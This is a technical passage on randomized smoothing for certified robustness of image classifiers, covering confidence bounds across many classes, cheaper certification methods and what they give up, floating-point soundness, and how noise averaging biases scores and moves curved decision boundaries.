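The middle temperature does best because it preserves most of the large leads without treating narrow defeats as total defeats. Most of the difference comes from the averages, since the confidence bounds lie only 0.006 to 0.015 below them. With fewer copies, the variance matters more. The best temperature also depends on how the leads are distributed. For example, if "cat" led by the same amount on every copy, a vote would give the largest radius.

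### The failure probability with several classes

CERTIFY uses the one-against-the-rest form of the radius, so it abstains whenever the leading class has half the votes or fewer. The full formula avoids this, but it also needs an upper bound on p_B, and the two bounds have to share the failure probability.

Earlier papers allowed each bound a failure probability of α/2. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* argues that this is an error because the sample also determines which class counts as the runner-up, so the method is using an interval for every class, and all the intervals must hold at once. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of intervals. This keeps the probability that at least one fails to at most α, because that probability is no greater than the sum of their separate failure probabilities. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and α = 0.001, each interval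 may then fail with a probability of at most one in a million. The paper also gives a numerical counterexample in which intervals at α/2 fail to reach the promised joint confidence.

Intervals at level α/2 seem to be enough for a valid certificate if a separate first batch has already fixed the leading class A, as in CERTIFY, even though the intervals don't all hold together with probability 1 − α. Let B be the rival with the highest true probability, p_B. B is a fixed class, even though nobody knows which. If the lower bound for A and the upper bound for B both hold, the largest upper bound among the rivals is at least p_B, so the radius is valid even if other intervals fail. The radius can be invalid only if one of those two bounds fails, so allowing each an error probability of α/2 is enough. This argument doesn't apply if the same votes both select A and estimate p_A, and in that case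 a correction over more classes is the safe choice.

The paper's remedy, the class partitioning method, is valid in either case and makes the correction smaller by grouping classes. It uses a first batch of 100 copies to identify the leading class and the runner-up, and puts all other classes in one group. As long as this group has more votes than the runner-up, the method moves the group's most frequent class into a group of its own. It then draws the main batch, divides α by the number of groups, and uses the largest upper bound among the rival groups as p_B. On ImageNet this typically gave three to five groups, so each bound could use between a third and a fifth of α instead of a thousandth.

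In an example like the earlier one, where A gets 60% of the votes and four rivals get 10% each, the exact radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.38. With 10,000 copies, CERTIFY's one-against-the-rest bound gives 0.11, the correction for 1,000 classes gives 0.35, and five groups give 0.36. For a unanimous vote, the one-against-the-rest bound has the highest ceiling, at 3.20σ, compared with 3.16σ for three groups and 2.99σ for 1,000 classes.

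The paper's experiments show the same pattern. They used 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. When heavy noise scattered the votes, the full correction did better than CERTIFY's bound, and partitioning matched the full correction. When noise was light and majorities were large, CERTIFY's bound did better, and partitioning came close. In between, partitioning was the best of the three, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet, which has more classes. Partitioning needs no extra runs of the network.

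### What it costs, and what cheaper methods give up

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image using 100,000 noisy copies, and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at that speed, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Most proposals for reducing this computing time also change the guarantee that the certificate provides.

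Sampling can stop early when the answer is already clear, without weakening the guarantee, if the confidence bound is designed for it. An ordinary bound isn't, because checking it repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment gives many chances to be wrong. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that all hold together with probability 1 − α, so the user may stop at any time. Voráček applied such sequences to randomized smoothing in 2024. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that his method took 1.2 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, against 9.8 for standard sampling, and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, against 123.5. Certified accuracy hardly changed. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it was 40.9%, compared with 41.4% for standard sampling.

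Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, runs the network once on the clean image instead of on many noisy copies. It calculates how the features before the last layer would respond to a small change in the input. It treats this response as linear and approximates the logits under noise by a normal distribution, which also includes some uncertainty about the last layer's weights. It then replaces the normal distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities, and draws 100,000 samples from it. This takes little compute because it doesn't involve the network. The method counts how often the leading class has the highest probability, applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the count and uses the ordinary radius formula.

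This took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, it reduced the time for a compact network from 691 seconds to 1.4, a factor of 494. But the confidence bound applies to samples from the Dirichlet distribution, while the theorem requires f's own predictions on noisy inputs. Drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for this difference. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the Dirichlet step, but it contains an unspecified constant and assumes that the logits vary little. It also doesn't cover the linear approximation, which they justify for small noise vectors, whereas at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28.

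Lin and colleagues' own results suggest that the approximation fails badly. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, direct sampling certified 8.4% of the test images at radius 0, and Laplace-bridged smoothing certified 85.4%. Certifying an image correctly at radius 0 means claiming only that more than half of its noisy copies receive the right label. If both figures describe the same network at the same noise level, as the experimental setup indicates, this claim is false for about 77% of the images. The gap is better read as evidence that the method certifies something other than the smoothed classifier, although Lin and colleagues present it as an advantage of not needing noise in training. Neither the per-input guarantee nor an average one then holds.

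RRISE replaces sampling with a second network, trained to predict the vote shares from the clean image. Park and colleagues first compute the vote shares for all training images by sampling, then train only the final part of a copy of the base classifier to predict them. The new network may be overconfident, so they measure its errors on a separate calibration set. For each calibration image, they subtract a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true vote share from the predicted share. They choose a single allowance at least as large as nearly all of these differences and subtract it from every later prediction before computing the radius. If the network predicts a share of 0.97 and the allowance is 0.05, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.70 instead of 0.94.

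Park and colleagues report certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of direct sampling, using one run of the new network instead of up to 10,000 runs of the old one. Including the preparation, their method takes less computation than direct sampling after roughly 100,000 inputs. They guarantee that the radius is valid with at least the chosen probability for a new input drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. They also prove that the new network's prediction agrees with that of g whenever the certificate holds and the radius is positive.

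This probability is an average over inputs. CERTIFY would give a false certificate for a particular difficult image at most once in 1,000 attempts, whereas RRISE could give a false one for that image every time, provided that such images are rare. The certificate also doesn't guarantee the deployed system's predictions under attack. It covers only the constancy of g around the clean image, but the system returns the new network's prediction. An attacker's altered image doesn't come from the calibration distribution, so the theorem doesn't rule out the new network's prediction differing from g's there. To use the certificate against an attacker, the system would have to return g's own prediction, which requires sampling.

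Proxy certificates, the method of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also guarantee an average over inputs, but they do cover altered ones. The proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the base classifier and approves the prediction if its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the method runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Only images that the full certificate rejects can lead to a false approval, so it looks for the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves any of them. An attacker could raise the approval rate by altering the input, but approval under noise is itself a yes-or-no vote, and the worst-case formula limits how much its probability can change. To keep false approvals below 5% at distance r, the rate on clean calibration images therefore has to stay below

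Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At σ = 0.5 this is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.41% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The calibration formula adds one false approval as a safety margin, so with 500 images the measured rate is at least 0.2%, and no threshold can satisfy the condition at r = 0.75.

On ImageNet with a 50-layer residual network, the proxy reduced the runs needed for the certificate from 1,950 to one. The label still took a majority vote over 50 copies, so the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51. Certified accuracy at radius 0.14 was 48.5%, against 56.1% for the full procedure with 2,000 copies. The gap grew with the radius, with accuracies of 41.7% against 53.6% at 0.25 and 28.0% against 47.6% at 0.5. Calibrating with up to 20,000 noisy copies per image extends the method to radius 0.75 without adding any computation later.

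The remaining guarantee limits how often the system approves a prediction that an attacker has flipped, as a share of all inputs. The share among approved inputs can be higher. At radius 0.5 the proxy approved 29% of the images, so a limit of 5% of all inputs would allow about one approval in six to be false. The measured upper estimate was much lower, at 0.26% of all inputs. The limit also holds only on average over calibration sets, and one run with a vision transformer at radius 0 exceeded it, with 5.8%. It doesn't apply to each class separately, so a rare class could have a much higher error rate. The paper recommends the method for uses that tolerate such errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. In the second use, where the full procedure is applied to every input that the proxy rejects, the average number of runs at radius 0.14 fell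 by a factor of 2.4, to 829.

### Rounding errors

All these procedures assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating point, a format with limited precision. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein showed in 2022 that rounding can invalidate certificates. For both linear classifiers and neural networks, they found perturbations that change the prediction even though the computer calculates that they lie within the certified radius. They fix this with interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed lower and upper limits at every step of a calculation and so never rounds a radius up.

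Rounding errors can also make the guarantee false, as Voráček and Hein showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2023). When a program adds noise to an input x, it rounds the sum to the nearest number it can store. In the common 32-bit format, numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0000001 apart, and numbers near 0 are much closer together, so the possible sums depend on x. A base classifier that examines the last digits can sometimes distinguish noisy copies of x from noisy copies of a neighbouring input far more reliably than the overlap of the two noise distributions should allow. Voráček and Hein constructed an example in which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at distance 0.8, and used the same effect to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10.

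Voráček and Hein's repair works because the theorem allows any base classifier, including one that first rounds its input to a fixed grid. If the program draws the rounded noisy input with exactly the right probabilities, the certificate is valid for that classifier. Digital images have only 256 levels per colour value, so a program can do this with whole numbers and fair coin flips, almost as fast as before. For the image classifiers they tested, the sound certificates were very similar to the standard ones. Ordinary trained networks apparently don't rely on the last digits, so the main danger is a base classifier built to obtain false certificates.

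## How does averaging over noise change a continuous score?

Let f be one continuous score of the base model, such as the probability it gives to "cat", and let f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] be its average over noise ε of level σ. The smoothing bias, f_σ(x) − f(x), depends on how f curves, and averaging over more noisy copies does not remove it. When the noise is small and f is smooth, averaging lowers the score where f curves downwards and raises it where f curves upwards.

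### Where the Laplacian comes from

With a single input coordinate, a Taylor series gives the score on a noisy copy:

f(x + ε) = f(x) + f′(x)ε + f″(x)ε²/2 + f‴(x)ε³/6 + f⁗(x)ε⁴/24 + …

Averaging replaces each power of ε with its mean. The odd powers have mean 0 because ε and −ε are equally likely. The mean of ε² is σ² and the mean of ε⁴ is 3σ⁴, so the second-order term becomes (σ²/2)f″(x) and the fourth-order term (σ⁴/8)f⁗(x).

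With several coordinates, the series also contains products such as ε₁ε₂. These average to 0 because the noise in different coordinates is independent. Only the squares survive at second order, and each coordinate contributes σ²/2 times its own second derivative. The sum of these second derivatives is the Laplacian, and the whole series is

f_σ(x) = f(x) + (σ²/2)Δf(x) + (σ⁴/8)Δ²f(x) + …,

where Δ²f is the Laplacian of the Laplacian. Bird, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Stochastic Variational Optimization*, derived the σ² term for a different purpose, which was to minimise a function by sampling it at random points.

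The slope of f doesn't appear in the result, since copies on the uphill side offset copies on the downhill side. At a peak every direction leads down, so the average is lower than the peak, and in a valley it is higher. Bird and colleagues state this for all minima and maxima. It holds at any σ for global maxima and minima, but at a local peak it holds for small σ and can fail for larger σ, because wider noise can reach a higher peak nearby. At a saddle point, the upward and downward curvature can cancel. For example, x₁² − x₂² has a Laplacian of 0 everywhere and no smoothing bias at any σ.

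For a quadratic score, the series stops after the σ² term, so the bias is exactly (σ²/2)·trace(H), where H is the matrix of second derivatives and trace(H) is the Laplacian. For example, f(x) = 0.8 − 0.4x₁² + 0.1x₂² has second derivatives −0.8 and 0.2, so its Laplacian is −0.6 and the bias at σ = 0.5 is −0.075 at every input.

A Laplacian of 0 at one point doesn't rule out a bias there. Bird and colleagues tested the average of x_i⁴ over 100 coordinates, whose smoothing bias is 6σ² times the average of x_i², plus 3σ⁴. At the origin, the Laplacian is 0 but the bias is 3σ⁴, or 0.19 at σ = 0.5.

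### Tiny curvatures add up over many coordinates

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. Suppose the second derivatives of a score along these coordinates average −0.001. Changing a single coordinate by 0.5 then typically lowers the score by about 0.0001 through curvature. But the second derivatives sum to a Laplacian of −3.07, so the σ² term predicts a bias of −0.10 at σ = 0.25 and −0.38 at σ = 0.5.

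The bias has an exact formula for the bell-shaped score f(x) = exp(−‖x − c‖²/2000). This score peaks at 1 at the point c, where its second derivative in every direction is −0.001. Its average at c over noise in d coordinates is (1 + σ²/1000)^(−d/2), which gives the following biases for d = 3,072.

| σ | σ² term | Exact bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.38 | −0.32 |
| 1 | −1.54 | −0.78 |

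At σ = 1 the σ² term predicts a fall of more than 1, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1.

The bias is so large because the noise vectors are long. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) note in *SmoothHess* that Gaussian noise in many dimensions lies close to a sphere of radius σ√d. At σ = 0.5 this radius is 27.7, and at that distance from c the bell-shaped score has fallen to 0.68, almost exactly the smoothed score at c. A perturbation of length 1 from c lowers the score by only 0.0005. A model's score can therefore be nearly constant over the distances an attacker uses and still have a large smoothing bias.

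### The heat equation

The series is an approximation that requires f to have derivatives, but an exact equation describes how the average changes as noise is added:

∂f_σ/∂(σ²) = ½Δf_σ.

It follows because the variances of independent Gaussian noise add, so averaging over noise of variance v and then over a little more noise of variance h is the same as averaging once over noise of variance v + h. The first averaging makes the function smooth, even if f has kinks or jumps, so the series applies to the second. The second averaging changes the function by h/2 times its Laplacian, plus terms of order h², which vanish from the rate of change as h goes to 0.

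The right-hand side contains the Laplacian of the smoothed score, not of the original. Adding up the changes from no noise to variance σ² gives the bias at any input where f is continuous:

f_σ(x) − f(x) = ½ ∫₀^(σ²) Δf_√v(x) dv.

The bias is half the noise variance times the Laplacian of the smoothed score, averaged over noise variances from 0 to σ². The σ² term uses Δf(x), the Laplacian before any smoothing, in place of that average.

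Physicists use the same equation for heat spreading through a solid, with temperature in place of the score and time in place of variance. Heat flows from hot spots to cold ones until the temperature evens out. *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) uses this link to imitate a smoothed model without sampling. It argues that a few steps of training with a penalty on the model's gradient approximately solve the heat equation, which gives roughly the same model as Gaussian averaging. *An axiomatized PDE model of deep neural networks* (2023) treats the layers of a network as steps in time. In that description, randomized smoothing spreads the input once, at time 0, whereas the paper's own training method adds some spreading at every step.

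### Noise that is wide compared with the bends

The wave cos(kx) illustrates when the σ² term stops being useful. Its Laplacian is −k² times the wave itself, so by the heat equation, averaging over noise keeps the wave's shape and multiplies its height by exp(−k²σ²/2). This factor depends only on the product kσ, which compares the noise level with the width of the bends. The table gives the remaining height of a wave of height 1.

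| kσ | Exact | Up to σ² | Up to σ⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −3.50 | 6.63 |

Averaging over noise removes fine detail first and preserves slow trends. At σ = 0.5, a wave that repeats every 6.3 units keeps 88% of its height, while one that repeats every 1.6 units keeps 14%. An approximation that stops at the σ² term is accurate for the first wave (kσ = 0.5) but gives the second (kσ = 2) the wrong sign. Adding the σ⁴ term improves the approximation when there is little noise but worsens it when there is a lot.

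### Kinks

Many image classifiers use the ReLU function, max(0, x), inside their layers. It is 0 for negative inputs and rises with slope 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the kink, where none exists. At the kink, half of the noisy copies give 0 and the other half give ε. The mean of |ε| is σ√(2/π), and half of that is the bias:

σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ.

At σ = 0.5, the bias at the ReLU's kink is 0.20. Halving σ halves this bias, whereas it would cut the bias of a smooth function to about a quarter. The bias falls quickly away from the kink, to 0.083σ at a distance of σ and 0.0085σ at 2σ. The heat equation gives the same bias at the kink, because the Laplacian of the smoothed ReLU there is 1/(σ√(2π)).

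General bounds for functions with kinks are also proportional to the noise level. For a function with slope at most L in d coordinates, a comparison in *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) lists a bias limit of Lσ√d. A cone, f(x) = L‖x − c‖, comes very close to this limit at its tip, since every direction leads up. The bias of a single ReLU at its kink is 0.40σ in any number of dimensions, because only the noise across the kink matters. For convex functions, *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) gives an increase of between 0 and μL when the averaging is over a ball of radius μ instead of Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, the Gaussian limit is 27.7L, so for a score between 0 and 1 it is informative only if L is below 0.036.

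A ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, and its bias depends on how σ compares with the size of the pieces. Suppose straight segments of width 0.1 approximate x², with a kink at 0. With σ = 0.01, only that kink affects the bias at 0, which is 0.0008, eight times the bias for x². With σ = 0.5, the noise covers many segments and the bias is 0.252, compared with 0.25 for x². So a ReLU network can behave like a smoothly curved function under heavy noise, even though its Laplacian is 0 almost everywhere.

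Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derive exact formulas for the mean output of ReLU, sine and several other layers under Gaussian noise. The formulas give the exact average output of any network with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, their method approximates each layer's output as normally distributed, and they construct a small network of step functions on which the error can be arbitrarily large.

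Kuang and Lin also prove that replacing a smooth network with its tangent at the clean input generally leaves an error proportional to the noise variance, because the tangent has no smoothing bias. Laplace-bridged smoothing makes a similar replacement, which is probably one reason it certified far more CIFAR-10 images at radius 0 than direct sampling.

### Averaging logits or averaging probabilities

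*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* defines the smoothed classifier by converting the logits to probabilities, with softmax or a similar function, and then averaging over the noise. Averaging the logits before converting them gives a different model with a different bias. The difference follows from the chain rule, but no published experiment appears to have measured it.

With two classes, let m be the lead of "cat" in logits and p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) its probability. The chain rule gives

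Δp = p(1 − p)Δm + p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)‖∇m‖².

The first term depends on the curvature of the logits, and the second on their slope. The second term is negative when p is above one half and positive when p is below, so averaging probabilities pulls confident scores towards one half even where the logits have no curvature.

Suppose m is a linear function of the input, with p = 0.9 on the clean image. The average of the logits has no bias, so converting it to a probability gives 0.9 at any noise level. If the noise moves m with a standard deviation of 1, the average probability is 0.87, close to the 0.86 predicted using the σ² term. With a standard deviation of 3, the average probability is 0.74, but the prediction is 0.58.

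Averaging logits and averaging probabilities can also favour different classes. If "cat" leads by 0.8 logits on 80% of the noisy copies and trails by 4 on the other 20%, its average lead is −0.16, so averaging logits returns the other class. Its average probability is 0.56, so averaging probabilities returns "cat". A few extreme logits can outweigh many moderate ones, but probabilities stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much each copy can shift the average.

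The certificate also depends on this limit on the range. *Learning Physics-Informed Neural Networks without Stacked Back-propagation* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that if |f| never exceeds F, the slope of f_σ is at most (F/σ)√(2/π). Subtracting one half from a probability gives F = 0.5 without changing any slope, so the bound becomes 1/(σ√(2π)), as in the proof for scores. Logits have no fixed range, so this argument does not bound their slope after smoothing.

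Knowing the slope of the base score helps further. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) bounds the slope of the average by

L·erf(r/(2√2·Lσ)),

where L is the largest slope of the base model, r is the size of its output range and erf is the error function, a rescaled version of Φ. With L = 1, r = 1 and σ = 0.5, this gives 0.68. The range alone gives 0.80 and the base slope alone gives 1.

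### Estimating the Laplacian from the same noisy copies

The noisy scores collected for a certificate also contain information about curvature. Stein's identity, which dates from 1972, moves the derivatives from f to the Gaussian density, where they are easy to calculate. For the Laplacian it gives

Δf_σ(x) = E[((‖ε‖² − σ²d)/σ⁴)·f(x + ε)].

The weight on f is positive for copies with more noise than average and negative for copies with less, so the formula compares scores far from x with scores closer to it. If scores tend to be lower farther from x, the Laplacian is negative and more noise would lower the average further.

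He and colleagues used the identity to train networks that solve differential equations, because it needs only ordinary runs of the network. A sample average of the formula is unbiased for Δf_σ. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance Stable Gaussian Smoothing Estimator for Arbitrary High-order Derivatives* that it is biased for Δf, with a bias of order σ² when f is smooth.

The Laplacian estimate is very noisy in high dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, the weight has a standard deviation of about 313. If the score averages 0.9, an estimate from 10,000 noisy copies has a standard error of about 2.8, nearly as large in magnitude as the Laplacian of −3 in the earlier example. The corresponding error in the smoothing bias is about 0.35.

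Subtracting a constant baseline from every score reduces the error. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that any such baseline leaves the estimate unbiased, because the weights average to 0. If the scores vary around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, subtracting 0.9 lowers the error in the estimated bias from 0.35 to about 0.04.

Another method runs the network on mirrored pairs of inputs, x + ε and x − ε, and uses f(x + ε) + f(x − ε) − 2f(x), in which the slope cancels. For a smooth f, the standard deviation of the plain estimate grows as 1/σ² when σ shrinks. Subtracting f(x) as a baseline reduces the growth to 1/σ, and with mirrored pairs the standard deviation stays bounded. He and colleagues give the first two rates for the variance, but the expansion by Fang and colleagues confirms that they apply to the standard deviation. The two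 runs in a mirrored pair aren't independent, so each pair can count as only one draw in a certificate that reuses these runs.

Fang and colleagues extend the pairs to n points on a circle in the complex plane, which reduces the error in estimating Δf to order σⁿ. Their proof requires f to be analytic (equal to its Taylor series) near x, so it doesn't cover an input at a kink of a ReLU network.

### What SmoothHess measured on ReLU networks

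Automatic differentiation reports a Hessian of 0 at almost every input of a ReLU network, and averaging those zeros over noise still gives 0. The Hessian of the averaged network is a different object and generally isn't 0. Torop and colleagues proved that it can be computed from gradients alone:

Hessian of f_σ at x = E[ε∇f(x + ε)ᵀ]/σ².

Lei, Pong and colleagues (2026) prove the same formula in *A Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order method for Goldstein second-order stationarity* for functions whose gradient changes at a limited rate, which rules out functions with kinks. Torop and colleagues require only a limited slope, so their proof also covers ReLU networks, whose functions can have kinks.

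To test their estimate of the mixed second derivative against a known answer, Torop and colleagues trained a ReLU network to reproduce the function Kx₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin. The derivative averages 2.5 over the quadrants, and their estimate at the origin was close to 2.5 at every noise variance above about 0.003. At smaller variances, the estimate reflected small irregularities in the trained network.

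They then tested how well a quadratic built from the smoothed gradient and Hessian predicts the original network's output near a test image. The table gives the quadratic's mean squared error, over a ball around the image, in predicting the logit of the predicted class for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

| Approximation | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
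| Smoothed gradient | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed gradient and Hessian | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.12 |
| Gradient and Hessian with rounded ReLUs | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.25 |

The method in the last row replaces every ReLU in the network with a smooth curve. The Gaussian version had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and radius, although Torop and colleagues tried only three noise levels for it, compared with more than 100 settings for the rounded ReLUs.

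These results are good evidence that ReLU networks have real curvature on average, but they don't measure the smoothing bias of a certified classifier. The noise levels on CIFAR-10 were between about 0.002 and 0.018, at least 14 times smaller than the 0.25 to 1 that certificates typically use. The quadratic also started from the original score f(x) instead of the average f_σ(x), so the comparison left out the bias at the centre.

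The full Hessian has d² entries, about 10¹⁰ for an ImageNet image, and Torop and colleagues name this size as the method's main limitation. The smoothing bias needs only the trace, which is the average of ε·∇f(x + ε)/σ² over noisy copies of the input. Each copy requires one gradient and yields one number.

### Can the bias be subtracted?

Since the leading term of the bias is proportional to σ², averages at two noise levels can cancel it. Noise of level √2σ has twice the variance, so its σ² term is twice as large. Combining the two averages gives

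2f_σ(x) − f_√2σ(x) = f(x) − (σ⁴/4)Δ²f(x) + …

The correction is Richardson extrapolation, a standard numerical technique, and its effect on certificates follows from the results above. For the bell-shaped score at σ = 0.5, it reduces the bias from −0.32 to −0.10. It restores a wave with kσ = 1 from 61% to 85% of its original height. At the kink of a ReLU, it removes only 41% of the bias, because the bias there grows with σ instead of σ².

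The corrected score can leave the range from 0 to 1. For example, a score on CIFAR-10 images might be 1 within a distance of 33 from x and 0 beyond that. At σ = 0.5, nearly all noise vectors have length about 28, so f_σ(x) = 1 and there is no bias to correct. At √2σ, their length is about 39, so f_√2σ(x) = 0 and the corrected score is 2.

The standard certificate assumes a base score between 0 and 1, as the restatement of the theorem in *GSmooth* (2022) makes explicit, so it doesn't apply to the corrected score. A weaker certificate does, because each of the two averages still obeys its own limit. Suppose that there are two classes, that σ = 0.5, and that the leading class has an average score of 0.8 at σ and 0.7 at √2σ. The corrected score is 0.9. Within distance r it is at least

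2Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.8) − r/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.7) + r/(√2σ)),

which stays above one half up to r = 0.23. The uncorrected average of 0.8 has a certified radius of 0.42. The correction raises the score and cuts the radius by almost half, and it also needs a second set of noisy runs and doubles the sampling error in f_σ.

Subtracting (σ²/2)Δf_σ from the smoothed score f_σ requires only one noise level and leaves a remainder half as large as the correction that uses two. But estimating this term with Stein's identity multiplies the score on each noisy copy by a random weight, whose standard deviation is about 39 for a CIFAR-10 image. This makes the range of the corrected score too wide for a useful certificate.

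A perfect correction would return f itself, which has no guarantee. Accuracy and the guarantee conflict most where f is steep. At σ = 0.5, the average of a score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 0.80 per unit of distance. If f rises from 0 to 1 between two inputs that are 0.2 apart, the average rises by at most 0.16, so it differs from f by at least 0.42 at one of them. The same holds for any corrected score with this slope limit.

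## What changes when each noisy copy returns a label instead of a score?

A majority vote averages a function that is 1 wherever the base classifier f returns class A and 0 elsewhere. This function is constant on each side of the decision boundary, so its Laplacian is 0 away from the boundary, and so is the σ² term of the smoothing bias. But A's share of the vote still differs from the label near every boundary, and the noise also moves any boundary that curves.

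### A flat boundary blurs but stays in place

At distance D inside a flat boundary, A's share of the vote is Φ(D/σ), as in the linear case earlier. Smoothing turns the label's jump from 1 to 0 into a gradual slope and leaves the boundary where it was.

The smoothing bias of the share is −Φ(−D/σ). At D = 0.5, it is −0.16 for σ = 0.5, −0.02 for σ = 0.25 and −0.00003 for σ = 0.125. The bias shrinks faster than any power of σ as the noise decreases, so every coefficient in a series of powers of σ² is 0, and adding terms doesn't help. The heat equation still gives the exact bias, because it uses the Laplacian of the smoothed share instead of the label's.

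*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2020) proves that, for any label function, the share smoothed with Gaussian noise has derivatives of every order, and its Taylor series around any input converges to it everywhere. An expansion in the input x therefore works at any fixed positive noise level, and only the expansion that starts from zero noise fails.

### How far a curved boundary moves

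Place the origin on the boundary, with one coordinate z pointing straight out of A's region and the other d − 1 coordinates y_i running along the boundary. After a suitable rotation, the boundary near the origin is

z = −½(κ₁y₁² + κ₂y₂² + …).

The numbers κ_i are the principal curvatures, positive where A's region bulges outward, and their sum K is the boundary curvature.

Now take an input on the z axis at height z₀. The noise changes its height by ε_z and moves it sideways by ε_i in each of the other coordinates. The noisy copy lands in A's region if

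ε_z < −z₀ − ½(κ₁ε₁² + κ₂ε₂² + …).

For given sideways noise, this has probability Φ(right-hand side/σ). Near 0, Φ is almost a straight line, so the average of this probability depends almost entirely on the mean of the right-hand side, which is −z₀ − σ²K/2. A's share is one half when that mean is 0, at z₀ = −σ²K/2. The boundary therefore moves towards its centre of curvature by

(σ²/2)K.

A's region shrinks where its boundary bulges outward and grows where it curves inward. For example, suppose one principal curvature is 0.5, as on a circle of radius 2, and the others are 0. At σ = 0.5, the law gives a shift of 0.0625, and the exact shift for the parabola is 0.061. At a point on the old boundary, 45% of the noisy copies are labeled A.

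Curvatures add up over coordinates just as second derivatives do. The boundary in the space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 principal curvatures. If each is 0.001, every cross-section looks like an arc of a circle with radius 1,000, but the curvatures sum to K = 3.07 and the boundary moves by 0.38 at σ = 0.5. The law is very accurate for this parabolic boundary because the sum of so many squared noise values hardly varies from one noisy copy to the next.

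The certified radius shrinks by the same amount. At distance D inside the old boundary, A's share is about Φ((D − σ²K/2)/σ), so the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives D − σ²K/2, which is the distance to the new boundary. For an input at D = 0.64, the flat boundary and the curved one with K = 3.07 compare as follows.

| σ | p_A, flat | Radius, flat | p_A, curved | Radius, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.64 | 0.985 | 0.54 |
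| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.19 | none for A |

With the curved boundary, more noise only reduces the radius, and at σ = 1 the vote returns the other class.

### The same operation in the study of moving surfaces

Merriman, Bence and Osher proposed this operation in 1992 to compute mean curvature flow, in which every point of a surface moves towards its centre of curvature at a speed equal to its curvature K. Their scheme lets heat spread out from a region for a short time h, takes the points where the temperature is at least one half as the new region, and repeats. Spreading heat for a time h is the same as averaging over Gaussian noise of variance 2h, as Rudd (2014) recalls in *Statistical exponential formulas for homogeneous diffusion*, so one step of the scheme is a majority vote with σ² = 2h. In time h, the flow moves the boundary by about hK = (σ²/2)K.

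The three inventors only conjectured that their repeated steps follow the flow, according to *A diffusion driven curvature flow* (2016). Proofs by Evans and by Barles and Georgelin followed soon afterwards, according to *Analysis of thresholding for codimension two motion by mean curvature* (2018). Their theorems describe the limit as the number of steps grows and the noise in each step shrinks. A smoothed classifier takes a single step with a lot of noise, so the accuracy of one step matters more here.

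Swartz and Yip (2017), in *Convergence of Diffusion Generated Motion to Motion by Mean Curvature*, bound the error of one step. They take the profile that heat would have across a flat boundary, centre it on the boundary moved by the flow, and estimate how far the true temperature departs from it. For a smooth boundary, one step differs from the flow by order h^(3/2), or σ³, and they add that a more careful calculation improves this to σ⁴. The parabola above is consistent with the better rate. Halving σ from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the error of the shift law from 0.0012 to 0.00008, a factor of about 15.

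It helps to check which curvature a formula in this literature uses, because Swartz and Yip define mean curvature as the average of the principal curvatures, while the heat scheme moves the boundary by their sum. For CIFAR-10 images, using the average would make the predicted shift 3,071 times too small. A vote among many classes corresponds to a version of the scheme with several regions, which is the subject of *Convergence of the thresholding scheme for multi-phase mean-curvature flow* (2016). The general results for that version are conditional, so the two-class theory is better established.

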